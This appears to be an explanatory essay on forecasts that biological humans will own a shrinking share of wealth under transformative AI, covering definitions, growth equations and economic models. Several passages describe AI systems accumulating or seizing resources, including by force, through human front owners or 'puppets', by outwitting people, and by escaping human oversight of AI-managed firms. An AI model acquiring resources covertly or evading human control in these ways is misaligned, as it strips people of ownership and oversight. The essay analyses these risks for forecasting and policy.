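# The falling share of the economy owned by biological humans: a forecast that fits both AI takeover and peaceful coexistence

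## What the human-owned share of the economy measures

Some economists and forecasters expect biological humans to own a shrinking share of the world's wealth and receive a shrinking share of its income as AI systems take over work and perhaps come to hold property of their own. They usually have in mind a world with transformative AI, meaning AI able to do every economically essential task without human labour. Because the forecast concerns a proportion, it could come true while people grew richer every year, or because AI systems had taken their property. Judging how likely or alarming it is requires first defining what the proportion includes.

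### Wealth, income and wages

Wealth is a stock, the value of what someone owns at a given moment minus what they owe. Our World in Data's *Wealth share richest 1 percent* (2026) counts housing, land, deposits, bonds and shares, and subtracts debts. Income is a flow, the wages, rent, interest and profit received over a year. World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality* puts the world's wealth in 2025 at more than six times its annual income, up from just over four times in 1995.

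For wealth, the human-owned share is

s = W_h / (W_h + W_a)

where W_h is the wealth of biological humans and W_a the wealth of AI systems. If humans held $300 trillion and AIs $100 trillion, s would be 75%. Today W_a is effectively zero and s is 100%.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) use nearly the same variable in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They define ζ_K (zeta) as the fraction of physical capital, such as machines, computers and robots, that autonomous AI owns, so humans own 1 − ζ_K. They first use the symbol for foreign owners and then extend it to AIs, pointing out that it makes no difference to a country's own people whether a foreigner or an AI collects the profit.

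A more familiar statistic is the labour share, the part of total income that workers receive as pay. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* defines capital as everything productive besides labour, including the scissors in a barber's shop. According to the World Inequality Lab, the labour share fell from about 61% of world income in 1980 to 53% in 2025. In the United States, it reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

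None of this moved the human-owned share, because humans also received the income that went to capital. The Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* notes that many American workers made up some of the difference through their retirement accounts as share prices soared. Trammell considers the extreme case, in which robots and computers no longer need human labour to be useful. The capital share then rises to 100% and the labour share falls to zero, but if humans own the machines, the human-owned share is still 100%.

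The two figures become linked once AIs own something. Leaving out taxes and transfers, the income equation in Growiec and colleagues' model implies

human share of income = π_H + (1 − ζ_K) π_K + (1 − ζ_AI) π_AI

Here π_H, π_K and π_AI are the fractions of all income that come from human work, physical capital and AI services, and ζ_AI is the fraction of AI services whose proceeds the AIs keep. In the model, the last term fades away in the long run because hardware becomes the scarce input, so this example leaves it out. If AIs own 30% of physical capital and wages make up half of all income, humans receive 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 85% of the total. If wages fall to nothing, humans receive 70%. While people still earn wages, the human share of income stays above the human share of capital, and the gap closes as wages disappear.

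A state could also raise the human share of income, without changing who owns the capital, by taxing AI-owned capital and paying every citizen a basic income.

### Owning, collecting and deciding

If a shipping company's shareholders are all human and its managers are all AIs, the human-owned share of the economy includes the whole company, even though the AIs choose the routes, negotiate the loans and decide how much profit to reinvest.

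In law, a company owns its assets and the shareholders own the company. National accountants already recognize that this account of ownership can be incomplete. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), a draft of the international rules for measuring economies, distinguishes an asset's legal owner, who can claim its benefits under the law, from its economic owner, who can claim the benefits of using it because they have accepted the risks. Under some leases, for example, a bank is the legal owner of a ship while the shipping company is its economic owner. Effective control, the power to decide how an asset is used, is different from both kinds of ownership, and a third party can hold it.

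The shareholders in the example have title and a right to the income, but the managers decide when to pay it out. If the managers reinvest all of it for thirty years, the shareholders own a larger and larger asset and receive nothing from it unless they sell. They have the formal power to dismiss the managers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that such powers would have much effect. AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee, and companies that insisted on strict human oversight would lose ground to those that did not. The paper calls the milder result "relative disempowerment", in which people keep substantial wealth, possibly living off capital they own, while their part in economic decisions dwindles. If s is measured by title, it could stay at 100% throughout.

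Something like it already exists. An ordinary saver may own a sliver of a start-up through a pension fund that invests in a venture capital fund. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses this chain as an example in which middlemen take a cut at every link and the saver has no say in what the start-up does.

Control also comes in degrees. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives citizens. Under a universal basic income, people receive cash and can influence the capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate it. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-earning assets, with or without voting rights. The scheme that gives citizens the most control provides every owner with a switch that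 can shut down their machines. The ranking is approximate because, as Trammell and Ho note, a democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might give people more influence than millions of scattered small holdings would.

The human-owned share, s, can differ between two economies in which people receive the same income. It would be low if citizens received a monthly basic income financed by taxing AI owners, and high if they received the same sum as dividends on their own shares.

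### Whom and what to count

A biological human is a person living in a human body. This excludes emulations, which are software copies of particular human minds and which nobody has yet made. If a billionaire commissions an emulation of herself, dies, and leaves it her estate, W_h falls by the full value of the estate, even though the emulation would probably consider itself the same owner.

People with cognitive enhancements, such as a future brain implant, are a borderline case. They live in human bodies, so the plain definition includes them. But Matthew Barnett, a researcher who expects the share to fall peacefully, predicts the decline for humans who do not upgrade and counts those who do among the winners, along with the AIs. UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, which draws on the economist Anton Korinek, makes the same division, with enhanced humans and superintelligent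 machines becoming vastly more productive than everyone else. If the rich were the first to take enhancements, excluding enhanced people from the definition could remove most human-held wealth from the measured share.

Current accounting rules barely provide for AI wealth, W_a. The UN Statistics Division's *Residence, institutional units and sectors*, another draft chapter of those rules, recognises two kinds of unit that can own assets: people, grouped into households, and legal or social entities such as corporations, non-profit institutions and governments. An AI system as such is neither. Unless a society's law or custom came to treat an AI as an entity in its own right, a statistician following these rules would record no AI wealth, regardless of what AI systems did in the economy.

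The obvious way to treat companies is to look through them and credit their assets to their shareholders. This works well for chains of ownership and badly for loops. Imagine two firms, each with machines worth 100, and each holding 99% of the other's shares. Humans hold the remaining 1% of both. The value v of either firm has to satisfy

v = 100 + 0.99v

which gives v = 10,000. The humans' 1% of each firm is worth 100, and their two stakes together are worth 200, exactly the value of all the machines. Looking through the loop therefore assigns everything to humans. Yet if cross-held shares carry votes, the two managements cast 99% of the votes at each other's meetings. If the firms then buy out the last 1%, the equation becomes v = 100 + v, which has no solution. The machines now have no owner outside the loop, and s has no definite value until someone decides by convention where to put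 them.

State ownership matters more in practice. According to the World Inequality Lab, private wealth is over 500% of world income and public wealth is 80–90%, so counting only household wealth would miss about a seventh of the total. Counting public property as human-owned is reasonable while humans run governments, but becomes doubtful to the extent that they stop.

Charitable trusts and other non-profits are harder to classify. Under the UN Statistics Division's draft, whoever controls a non-profit has no right to its surplus, so its wealth can't be credited to anyone behind it. For example, a philanthropist might endow a research foundation that is run by AIs, which put all its royalties into more research. No living person could spend the foundation's money or direct it, even though its founder was human and its purpose may be admirable.

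A firm can also have a human owner in name only. Growiec and colleagues suggest that an autonomous AI might act through legal personhood, authority to sign for its parent company, or human "puppets", or might act outside the law. A register of owners would show the first arrangement but could easily miss the others.

How much can such choices matter? The following world is invented. Its total wealth is 100.

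| Holding | Wealth | Human title | Human right to income | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households, and firms that humans own and manage | 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| Firms with human shareholders and AI managers | 20 | yes | yes | no |
| States with human governments | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Firms whose human owner is a front for an AI | 10 | yes | no | no |
| AI-run charitable foundations with human founders | 5 | yes | no | no |
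| Emulations | 5 | no | no | no |
| AIs with legal personhood | 10 | no | no | no |
| **Human-owned share** | | **85%** | **70%** | **50%** |

Counting emulations as human adds five percentage points to each column. Leaving states out of the calculation lowers the control figure from 50% to 44%. Even the 85% figure depends on a generous choice to count foundations as human-owned because humans founded them.

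The human-owned share usually means something close to the first column, which covers what biological humans own directly or through firms, funds and states. This version is the easiest to check against records, but it would also be the slowest to show a loss of control.

### What a single number can and cannot carry

A demographer can forecast what fraction of a country's people will live in cities without predicting whether drought or better wages will bring them there. The urban share is an abstraction in the forecaster's sense, a variable common to many detailed stories, so a forecaster can give it a probability without choosing among them. The human-owned share of the economy is also an abstraction in this sense.

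Growiec and colleagues specify the technology but leave people's preferences and the design of markets "deliberately underspecified", in order to isolate the effects that follow from the technology in most versions of the story. They concede that a full model might contain forces that weaken or strengthen those effects. In one of their scenarios, a dual economy, humans and autonomous AIs each own and accumulate capital. In the equations, ζ_AI goes to 1 whether the AIs gained control of their earnings because human managers granted it under competitive pressure or because the AIs took it by force.

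Combining separate stories into one claim is useful to forecasters because their probabilities add up. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that s falls below half by some date through seizure, and a 25% chance that it does so through lawful trade and investment. The combined chance is 35%. A second forecaster with the two numbers reversed also arrives at 35%, so the two can agree on the forecast while disagreeing about nearly everything that makes it matter. The combined claim is safer than either story alone because each added detail could turn out wrong. It still needs a date, a threshold and a rule for counting. In the invented world above, humans own less than 60% if ownership is counted by control, but not if it is counted by title.

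The human-owned share, s, does not measure how people live. Human wealth can grow while s falls, provided AI wealth grows faster. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an absolute form of disempowerment, in which AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. Either outcome could occur at the same value of s.

The value of s also does not depend on which humans are the owners. It could be 100% while most people owned almost nothing, and that would not take much of a change. According to the World Inequality Lab, the poorer half of the population holds between 1% and 5% of the wealth in every region of the world. Readers often confuse humanity's collective position with inequality between people. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* includes a note for readers who had mistaken a concern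 about the first for a concern about the second. Inequality can even fall while humanity's share shrinks. In Growiec and colleagues' dual economy, inequality among humans may decline again as the AI-owned fraction approaches 1, because the remaining human economy is comparatively stagnant and still runs on human work.

The change in s also doesn't depend on whether a transfer was voluntary or forced. A gift, a sale, a court judgment and a robbery of the same size all lower s by the same amount.

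The human-owned share, s, also wouldn't show whether its fall was reversible. If s fell below 50% because a parliament had allowed AIs to own companies, the parliament might later repeal the law and buy the companies back. But the same figure could also accompany the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which no parliament could undo because economic power brings political power and AI wealth would by then be shaping what parliaments did.

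## How the share could fall even while human wealth grows

How quickly the human-owned share of wealth falls depends on how much faster AI wealth grows than human wealth, and on how much AIs own at the start.

### The growth equation

Let g_h and g_a be the yearly growth rates of human wealth, W_h, and AI wealth, W_a. The ratio W_h/W_a equals s/(1 − s), and it grows at the rate g_h − g_a. Taking the logarithm of s/(1 − s) and differentiating gives

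(ds/dt) / [s(1 − s)] = g_h − g_a

which rearranges to

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g_h − g_a)

The sign of the gap determines whether the share rises or falls. The factor s(1 − s) is largest when s is 50% and close to zero when s is near 0% or 100%, so if the gap stays constant, the share falls slowly, then fast, then slowly again.

Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and AIs own the rest. Suppose also that human wealth grows at 10% a year and AI wealth at 30%, both compounded continuously. The human share reaches 50% when the ratio of human to AI wealth has fallen from 99:1 to 1:1, which takes ln(99)/0.2, or about 23 years. By then, human wealth has grown about tenfold and AI wealth nearly a thousandfold.

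| Years | Human-owned share of wealth | Human wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 64% | 7.4 |
| 23 | 50% | 10 |
| 30 | 20% | 20 |
| 46 | 1% | 100 |

If AI wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than human wealth, the human share takes about 153 years to fall from 99% to 50%. At growth rates of 2% for human wealth and 5% for AI wealth, human wealth would be about 21 times larger by then.

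Starting AIs with 0.01% of wealth instead of 1% only delays the point at which they own half of it from year 23 to year 46. But AIs own effectively nothing today, and growth can't begin from zero. Someone has to give them a first asset or let them earn one, or they have to take one.

Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that once human work no longer limits production, output could grow almost as fast as computing power accumulates, assuming that energy and other hardware keep up. Computing power has historically grown 20–30% a year, which puts 30% at the top of the range. But this rate applies to the whole economy, so a person who owned a proportional slice of it would also see their wealth grow at 30%. Fast growth alone therefore doesn't produce a 20-point gap.

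Whether people are "ten times richer" also depends on what they want to buy. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell imagined a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year while the price of robots collapses. The owner's return is 10,000% measured in robots, but much less measured in the ballet performances those robots could buy.

### What could open a gap

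Each growth rate has the same parts:

g = r + (E − C)/W

Here r is the return on capital, E is earnings from work plus transfers received, C is consumption, and W is the group's wealth. A gap can come from any of these terms.

Based on the World Inequality Lab's figures, people's annual wages now equal between 8% and 9% of their wealth. If wages vanished, that income would go to the owners of capital, and people would lose whatever part went to AIs.

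Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages could collapse. Let output depend on technology A, labour L, capital K and land N:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · N^c, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. AI that can replace any worker acts like a huge increase in the labour supply, L. This example uses a Cobb-Douglas production function with invented exponents of a = 0.6 for labour, b = 0.3 for capital and c = 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls to 40% of its old level. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage is still only 79% of its old level because land is fixed, and technology would have to improve by about 26% to restore the old wage.

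Barnett thinks innovation could win this race for many years but not forever, since technology has physical limits. He guessed a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He was writing about wages, not welfare, and expected that dividends, government payments or charity could still support people well. In the framework of a review by Trammell and Korinek, full automation of production robustly lowers the labour share, while wages may rise or fall. This uncertainty about wages matters less for the human-owned share, because the protection wages give s depends on their size relative to wealth. Even rising wages lose their effect if wealth rises faster.

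AIs could meanwhile earn and save, which would have the greatest effect early on, while they own little. An AI with $1 million that earns and saves $300,000 a year grows 30% richer in the first year, before any return on its capital. This behaviour is plausible. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents had scarce resources and needed energy to keep running. The agents produced things, traded and negotiated over opportunities without any economic instructions. But the experimenters allowed them to hold resources, which current law does not.

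People's own purchases could add to AIs' earnings. Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, model people and AI agents who trade with each other over many periods. In their model, buying everything from AIs looks best in any single period because the AIs are cheaper and better, but it changes who holds the wealth later, and people don't get the money back if the AIs buy nothing from them.

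Transfers enter through the same term and can run in either direction. When s is 50%, a 10% yearly tax on AI wealth would close a 20-point gap if the people who received the money saved all of it.

Consumption may be the most persistent difference. In the Patel interview, Trammell said that someone who always wants more capital, perhaps to explore the universe, rationally saves a larger fraction of income than someone who eventually has enough, and so ends up with most of the wealth. Patel applied this to AIs, arguing that the fastest-growing agents or firms will come to dominate and are unlikely to be the ones that enjoy spending. The economist Alex Imas, also a guest, replied that wanting to accumulate wealth for its own sake is unusual, since people normally want it for comfort and status and then spend it. But a few exceptions would be enough to concentrate wealth in this way. Trammell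 noted that such people already exist and have not taken over because they die, and their heirs or foundations spend the money. An AI need not die, so it could keep accumulating indefinitely.

Finally, AIs could get better returns, perhaps because they choose investments more skilfully or because human savings sit in houses while data centres make the profits. Competition between firms could have a similar effect. A firm grows by reinvesting its earnings, so paying dividends to households slows its growth. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, therefore expects firms that pay households to lose out to firms that belong to other firms or have no effective owner. This could happen even if AIs owned nothing, and a strict count by legal title would not include an ownerless firm's wealth in the human share.

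Apart from that case, these differences reduce the human share only if AIs own property. Without AI ownership, human wealth would just grow more slowly, even if wages vanished and people spent heavily. AIs can save and earn better returns than people only if they hold property, whether in their own name or through a front.

People could also lose output without s falling, because human shareholders could keep title to every firm while it happened. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study profit-seeking firms that use AI to make, among other things, more AI. Machines programmed to favour making more machines can displace machines that simply produce efficiently. According to an earlier abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in 2023, if the AI is not perfectly transparent, the only stable competitive outcome cuts consumption to catastrophic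 levels.

### The dual economy

The model that supplied ζ_K, the AI-owned fraction of physical capital, also contains the most explicit published route to a share near zero. Growiec and colleagues start from a production function with two layers:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

K is physical capital, including computers and robots. S is the total supply of instructions for operating it, which come from human cognitive work (H) and AI software (AI). The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. A negative θ makes capital and instructions complements, so neither produces much without the other. For example, a warehouse of robots produces little with nothing to direct them.

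The value of ω depends on how capable AI is. When ω is negative, AI is a tool and people's work remains essential. With transformative AI, ω lies between 0 and 1, and software alone can supply all the instructions the economy needs.

Income goes to whatever is scarce. If AI stays a tool, or can do only some of the essential tasks, human work is scarce and wages keep a stable fraction of income in the long run. With transformative AI the limits are

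π_K → 1, π_H → 0, π_AI → 0

where the three terms are the fractions of income from physical capital, human work and AI services. The last limit looks odd at first, since AI is now doing all the thinking. The reason is that software is cheap to copy and hardware is not, so the owners of hardware collect the income. On the way there, the income share of AI services may soar for a while.

Up to this point the proceeds go to human-owned AI companies. In the dual economy, AIs come to manage the proceeds of their own services and buy machines with them, while still respecting human property. Growiec and colleagues expect human work to become negligible beside AI work and the human economy's share to vanish with it, so that ζ_K → 1. Growth accelerates, and AIs capture the whole acceleration. (They treat an outright seizure of human capital as a separate scenario.)

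### Does the AI-owned fraction have to reach 100%?

Negligible human work doesn't by itself imply negligible human ownership, because people can own capital without working. Who owns the capital later depends on how much humans and AIs each save, which Growiec and colleagues leave open.

Their conclusion follows if human-owned machines need human operators, which is how they picture the human side of the dual economy. Once every person has as many machines as they can direct, another machine adds almost nothing. The human economy then grows only as fast as human cognitive work, while the AI economy grows with its hardware, so ζ_K approaches 1.

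But the owner of a data centre doesn't have to write the software that runs in it. If people can rent their machines to AIs, human and AI capital earn the same return. Suppose wages are gone. Let c_h and c_a be what humans and AIs consume each year as a fraction of their own wealth, and let e_a be what AIs earn from their services as a fraction of theirs. The growth equation becomes

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(c_a − e_a − c_h)

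The human share stays constant when c_h = c_a − e_a. In the model's long run, AI services earn nothing, so e_a drops out, and humans keep their share if they consume no larger a fraction of their wealth than AIs do. The technology does not force ζ_K to 1.

The condition is still hard to meet, because if AIs reinvest everything, any human consumption lowers the share. If capital returns 30% and AIs consume nothing, the fall in the worked example takes 23 years when people spend 20% of their wealth each year and 153 years when they spend 3%.

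It is unclear what AIs would spend money on. Growiec and colleagues suggest they might buy more computers and robots or pay for research into better algorithms. Only buying hardware would raise the AI-owned share much, because income from software fades in this model. Humans could also give their savings to managers as patient as any rival. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, points out that AIs, unlike people, can have values that match their owners' and can pass those values on to new AIs, so the distribution of resources may become fixed. The owners would still have to limit their spending.

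Even a temporary period in which AIs earn money for their services could permanently lower s. Suppose humans own all the capital at first, wages have fallen to zero, AIs collect 20% of all income for their services, and everyone saves the same fraction of income. Human wealth then grows at 80% of the rate of total wealth. When total wealth has risen tenfold, human wealth has risen 6.3-fold and s is 63%. If the AIs' service income stops then, s stays at 63%, but if it continues, s keeps falling towards zero.

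Which of these happens depends on whether the supply of instructions keeps outgrowing the stock of hardware, and the paper's assumptions conflict on this point. AI services lose their whole share of income only if it does. But Growiec and colleagues also assume, as a baseline, that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Their production function then gives AI services a constant fraction of income, and AIs that owned those services could push ζ_K towards 1 even if they saved no more than people did.

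Surviving wages would stop the fall partway. With equal saving rates, the share settles at

s = π_H / (π_H + π_AI)

If wages stayed at 30% of income and AIs earned 10% for their services, humans would end up with 75% of the wealth.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) partly checks this with a simulation that does include saving. The simulated country has households, firms and a government, and it pays a foreign owner about an eighth of its output to use AI. The foreign owner also buys shares in the country's capital and gradually comes to hold about 70% of it. If the fee rises with automation to a quarter of output, or in the extreme case to nearly half, the foreign owner's share of the capital moves towards 100%.

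An AI that kept its own earnings would be in much the same position as that foreign owner. The simulation therefore suggests that the human-owned share would fall far and stay low if AI services kept earning, but would nearly vanish only if they earned more and more. Wossnig presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions. They also depend on policy. A tax on the fee where it arises slows the transfer of ownership, while a wealth tax on the country's residents cannot reach it.

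### Korinek's artificially intelligent agents

So far this section has covered AIs as savers and investors. Anton Korinek earlier described them in more basic terms, as a second population that competes with people for resources. He defines an artificially intelligent agent as a computer system that acts autonomously, senses and can affect its surroundings, and pursues goals, according to UVA Darden.

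Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, instead describes both as entities that absorb resources, supply labour, and grow or shrink in number depending on how much they absorb. The resources include food for people and electricity for machines. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until incomes are barely enough to live on.

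In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. If a machine produces less than its upkeep costs, people are best off without machines. If it produces more, the surplus can support more people.

Who gets the surplus depends on who owns the land (T). In what Korinek calls the human maximum, people receive their own wages and all the rent from land, while machines receive only their upkeep. He says this could mean either that people own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". At the opposite extreme, machines own the land and produce only for other machines. Korinek rejects the idea that such an economy would fail for lack of human customers.

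An example with invented numbers shows how human income can fall in absolute terms. Let α be 0.1, and let people start with an income of 100, made up of 90 in wages and 10 in land rent. Machines then multiply the effective supply of labour by 1,000, and everything they earn goes on their upkeep. Output and land rent rise about 500-fold, while the wage halves.

People who kept all the land now receive about 5,057, including 45 in wages. If they had sold all of it and spent the money, they would receive only the 45, even though the economy is 500 times larger. To be as well off as before, they would need to have kept about 1.1% of the land, and their income would then be 0.2% of the total. People's income can therefore stay the same while their share becomes tiny, but only if they still own some of what is scarce.

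Even the unchanged income is a little misleading. The example has a single product, and rent has risen 500-fold relative to it. Families who needed land for food and housing would find their 100 buying far less of both. This is why fixed resources matter so much in the more general version of the model, which has many goods. There Korinek shows that, if machine productivity keeps growing, both the value of human labour and the human population tend to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

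- AIs have no property rights, so that people stay at the human maximum.
- AIs have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
- Human labour is essential for making something that AIs cannot do without.

Transformative AI removes the last condition by definition. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) compares humans to horses, which lived alongside people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. The middle condition looks fragile, since data centres need land and energy too. A great deal then depends on property rights.

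AIs could gain control of resources within the law or outside it. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) lists an initial endowment, higher productivity and greater patience as lawful routes. The routes outside the law are outwitting people and using brute force, and he cites computer viruses as programs that already take resources without permission.

Korinek saw early signs of the competition in existing technology companies, which, according to UVA Darden, spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. He estimated that the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human side had almost stagnated. His slides re-sort the American national accounts for 2018, giving human consumption as 68% of GDP and investment, which he relabels "machine absorption", as 18%. He considers the machine figure far too low because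 firms record most of their spending on such systems as a running cost. However, investment also includes new houses, which raises the figure.

The technology companies had human shareholders, so their growth did not lower s, the share of the economy owned by biological humans. That growth shows that machines can take up an increasing part of an economy's output well before any machine owns anything.

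In his slides, Korinek proposes three remedies for the scarcity of fixed resources: a regular subsistence income for everyone, efforts to steer technological progress, and a "human reservation", meaning restricted property rights that only people hold. If people could sell the reservation, it might not last long, because AIs that are more patient and more productive than people could offer a price for land that most owners would accept.

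## The view that humans keep owning almost everything

The simplest reason to expect the human-owned share to stay near 100% is that AI systems are property. A combine harvester does the work of many farm hands, and the farmer who owns it keeps the income. If the harvester could also plan the season and sell the grain, the farmer would keep that income too. An AI system is also owned, as software and computers, so the income from its work goes to its owner, no matter how much of the world's work it does.

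As long as AIs own nothing, humans own everything, whatever happens to wages or growth. The view therefore doesn't depend on a forecast about jobs. It does assume that the law will keep treating AIs as things, and that owners will be able to enforce the law.

### Capital that no longer needs workers

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, which Trammell wrote with Patel in December 2025, describes where such a world could lead. The title plays on a 2013 book by the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

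In the past, capital and labour were complements. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer. When the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, so the concentration of wealth corrected itself.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is roughly the percentage by which firms change their mix of capital and labour when the relative price changes by 1%. In a standard production function,

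capital income / wage income = c · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is capital, L is labour and c is a constant. Suppose capital receives 40% of all income, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls to about 6%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 68%, and it approaches 100% as capital keeps accumulating.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Even so, the capital share hasn't collapsed, because most inventions save labour by letting each worker produce more. The share has historically stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries.

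Robots that could do any job would turn capital into a substitute for labour, because new machines would no longer need workers to operate them. Machines would stay useful as they multiplied, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. As the rich accumulated more capital, they would no longer push returns down and wages up.

Small differences in saving would then lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start equally rich and capital returns 30% a year, compounded continuously. If one family reinvests 90% of its income and the other 60%, their fortunes grow at 27% and 18% a year, and after 50 years the thriftier family is 90 times as rich as the other.

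Trammell and Patel expect patience to help decide who "inherits the earth", along with starting out rich, being able to bind oneself and one's heirs to a plan, and taking the right amount of risk. They describe the right amount with the Kelly rule, which sizes each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. On an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth. Someone who stakes everything each time will eventually lose it all, and someone who always stakes 1% will, in the long run, grow their wealth more slowly than someone who follows the rule.

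Today, entrepreneurs build new fortunes that overtake old ones. That stops once the entrepreneurs are machines that people own and leave to their heirs, and a family that spends its fortune can then no longer earn it back by working. Large investors may also keep getting better returns, because they can buy into promising firms before the public can. Since 2000, private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has grown from 8% to 19%.

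Trammell and Patel also expect charitable foundations to gain, especially those that spend slowly. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would barely slow the growth of a foundation that earned many times as much. If such foundations dominated the world, it would be hard to maintain that humans keep everything, because there might be no living person with a right to the income.

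### A constant share can hide extreme inequality

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

They inferred the last figure from the holdings of four groups. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of public stock, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorer half own 1%. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini would be 0.90. The actual Gini is probably higher, since holdings within the top 1% are surely very unequal.

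If wages disappeared and everyone's wealth were spread across all kinds of capital in the same proportions, the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help build robots. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth. Income might therefore end up distributed more like share ownership, and Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini of, say, 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate from then on. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

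Suppose humans own 100% of the economy throughout a tenfold rise in average income, from $100,000 to $1 million a person, and all income is distributed in proportion to ownership of public stock. The poorer half of the population would then receive 1% of the total, or an average of $20,000 each, before any taxes or transfers.

### Would wages really vanish?

The economist Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital has to grow without limit for wages to become negligible. Savers will keep adding machines only if the next one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting, a reward Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value annually because rapid progress makes it obsolete, so a new machine would have to earn at least 33%.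 If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

Whether 33% is hard to reach depends on how fast machines can reproduce. A robot factory that could build a second factory within a year would easily exceed it, at least until land or energy ran short. Albrecht's stronger point may be that even an economy heading for zero wages could take decades to get there.

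Wages might also survive because people want some things from other people. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell calls these human-intrinsic goods. A concert is an example if part of the point is to have human performers. His illustration uses a person whose satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. This person has no great love of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one. But the price of a good follows the value of one more unit of it, and that value drops fast once machine-made goods are plentiful. If L stays at 1, spending divides as follows.

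| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending that pays for human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Almost everyone with a job would then be a performer, an athlete or something similar, and people would spend nearly all their income on them. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* expresses a related hope that communities will form around human creators' work and that the creators will profit, though it acknowledges this may be wishful thinking.

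Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to approach zero, for several reasons. Many things besides human work will stay scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and raw materials. Armies, lawyers and advertisers each compete against rivals, so they may never have enough machines. Some people will always find a use for more capital, such as living longer or creating happy artificial minds.

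Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Trammell writes that he would pay not to watch most films, and he thinks even a free human performance could lose its audience in the same way if machines offered something far more absorbing.

His most developed argument is about new products. The formula above caps satisfaction at 11 units, but inventions raise the cap. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their extra money on songs. Instead, people invented cars and telephones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as rivals brought out new drinks.

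These are analogies, and Forethought's essay presents them as arguments of varying rigour. Trammell grants that machines may never replace Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen for their fans. He is also writing about labour's share of income, which could vanish even as absolute wages rose, because people might still gain from trading with machines. He thinks wages could also fall to zero.

Human-intrinsic goods would protect the human-owned share less than they protect jobs. When a human shareholder pays a banjo player, the money moves from one human to another and total human wealth stays the same. If AIs owned a large part of the economy, concerts would return wealth to humans only if AIs bought tickets.

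### Policies that would keep capital in human hands

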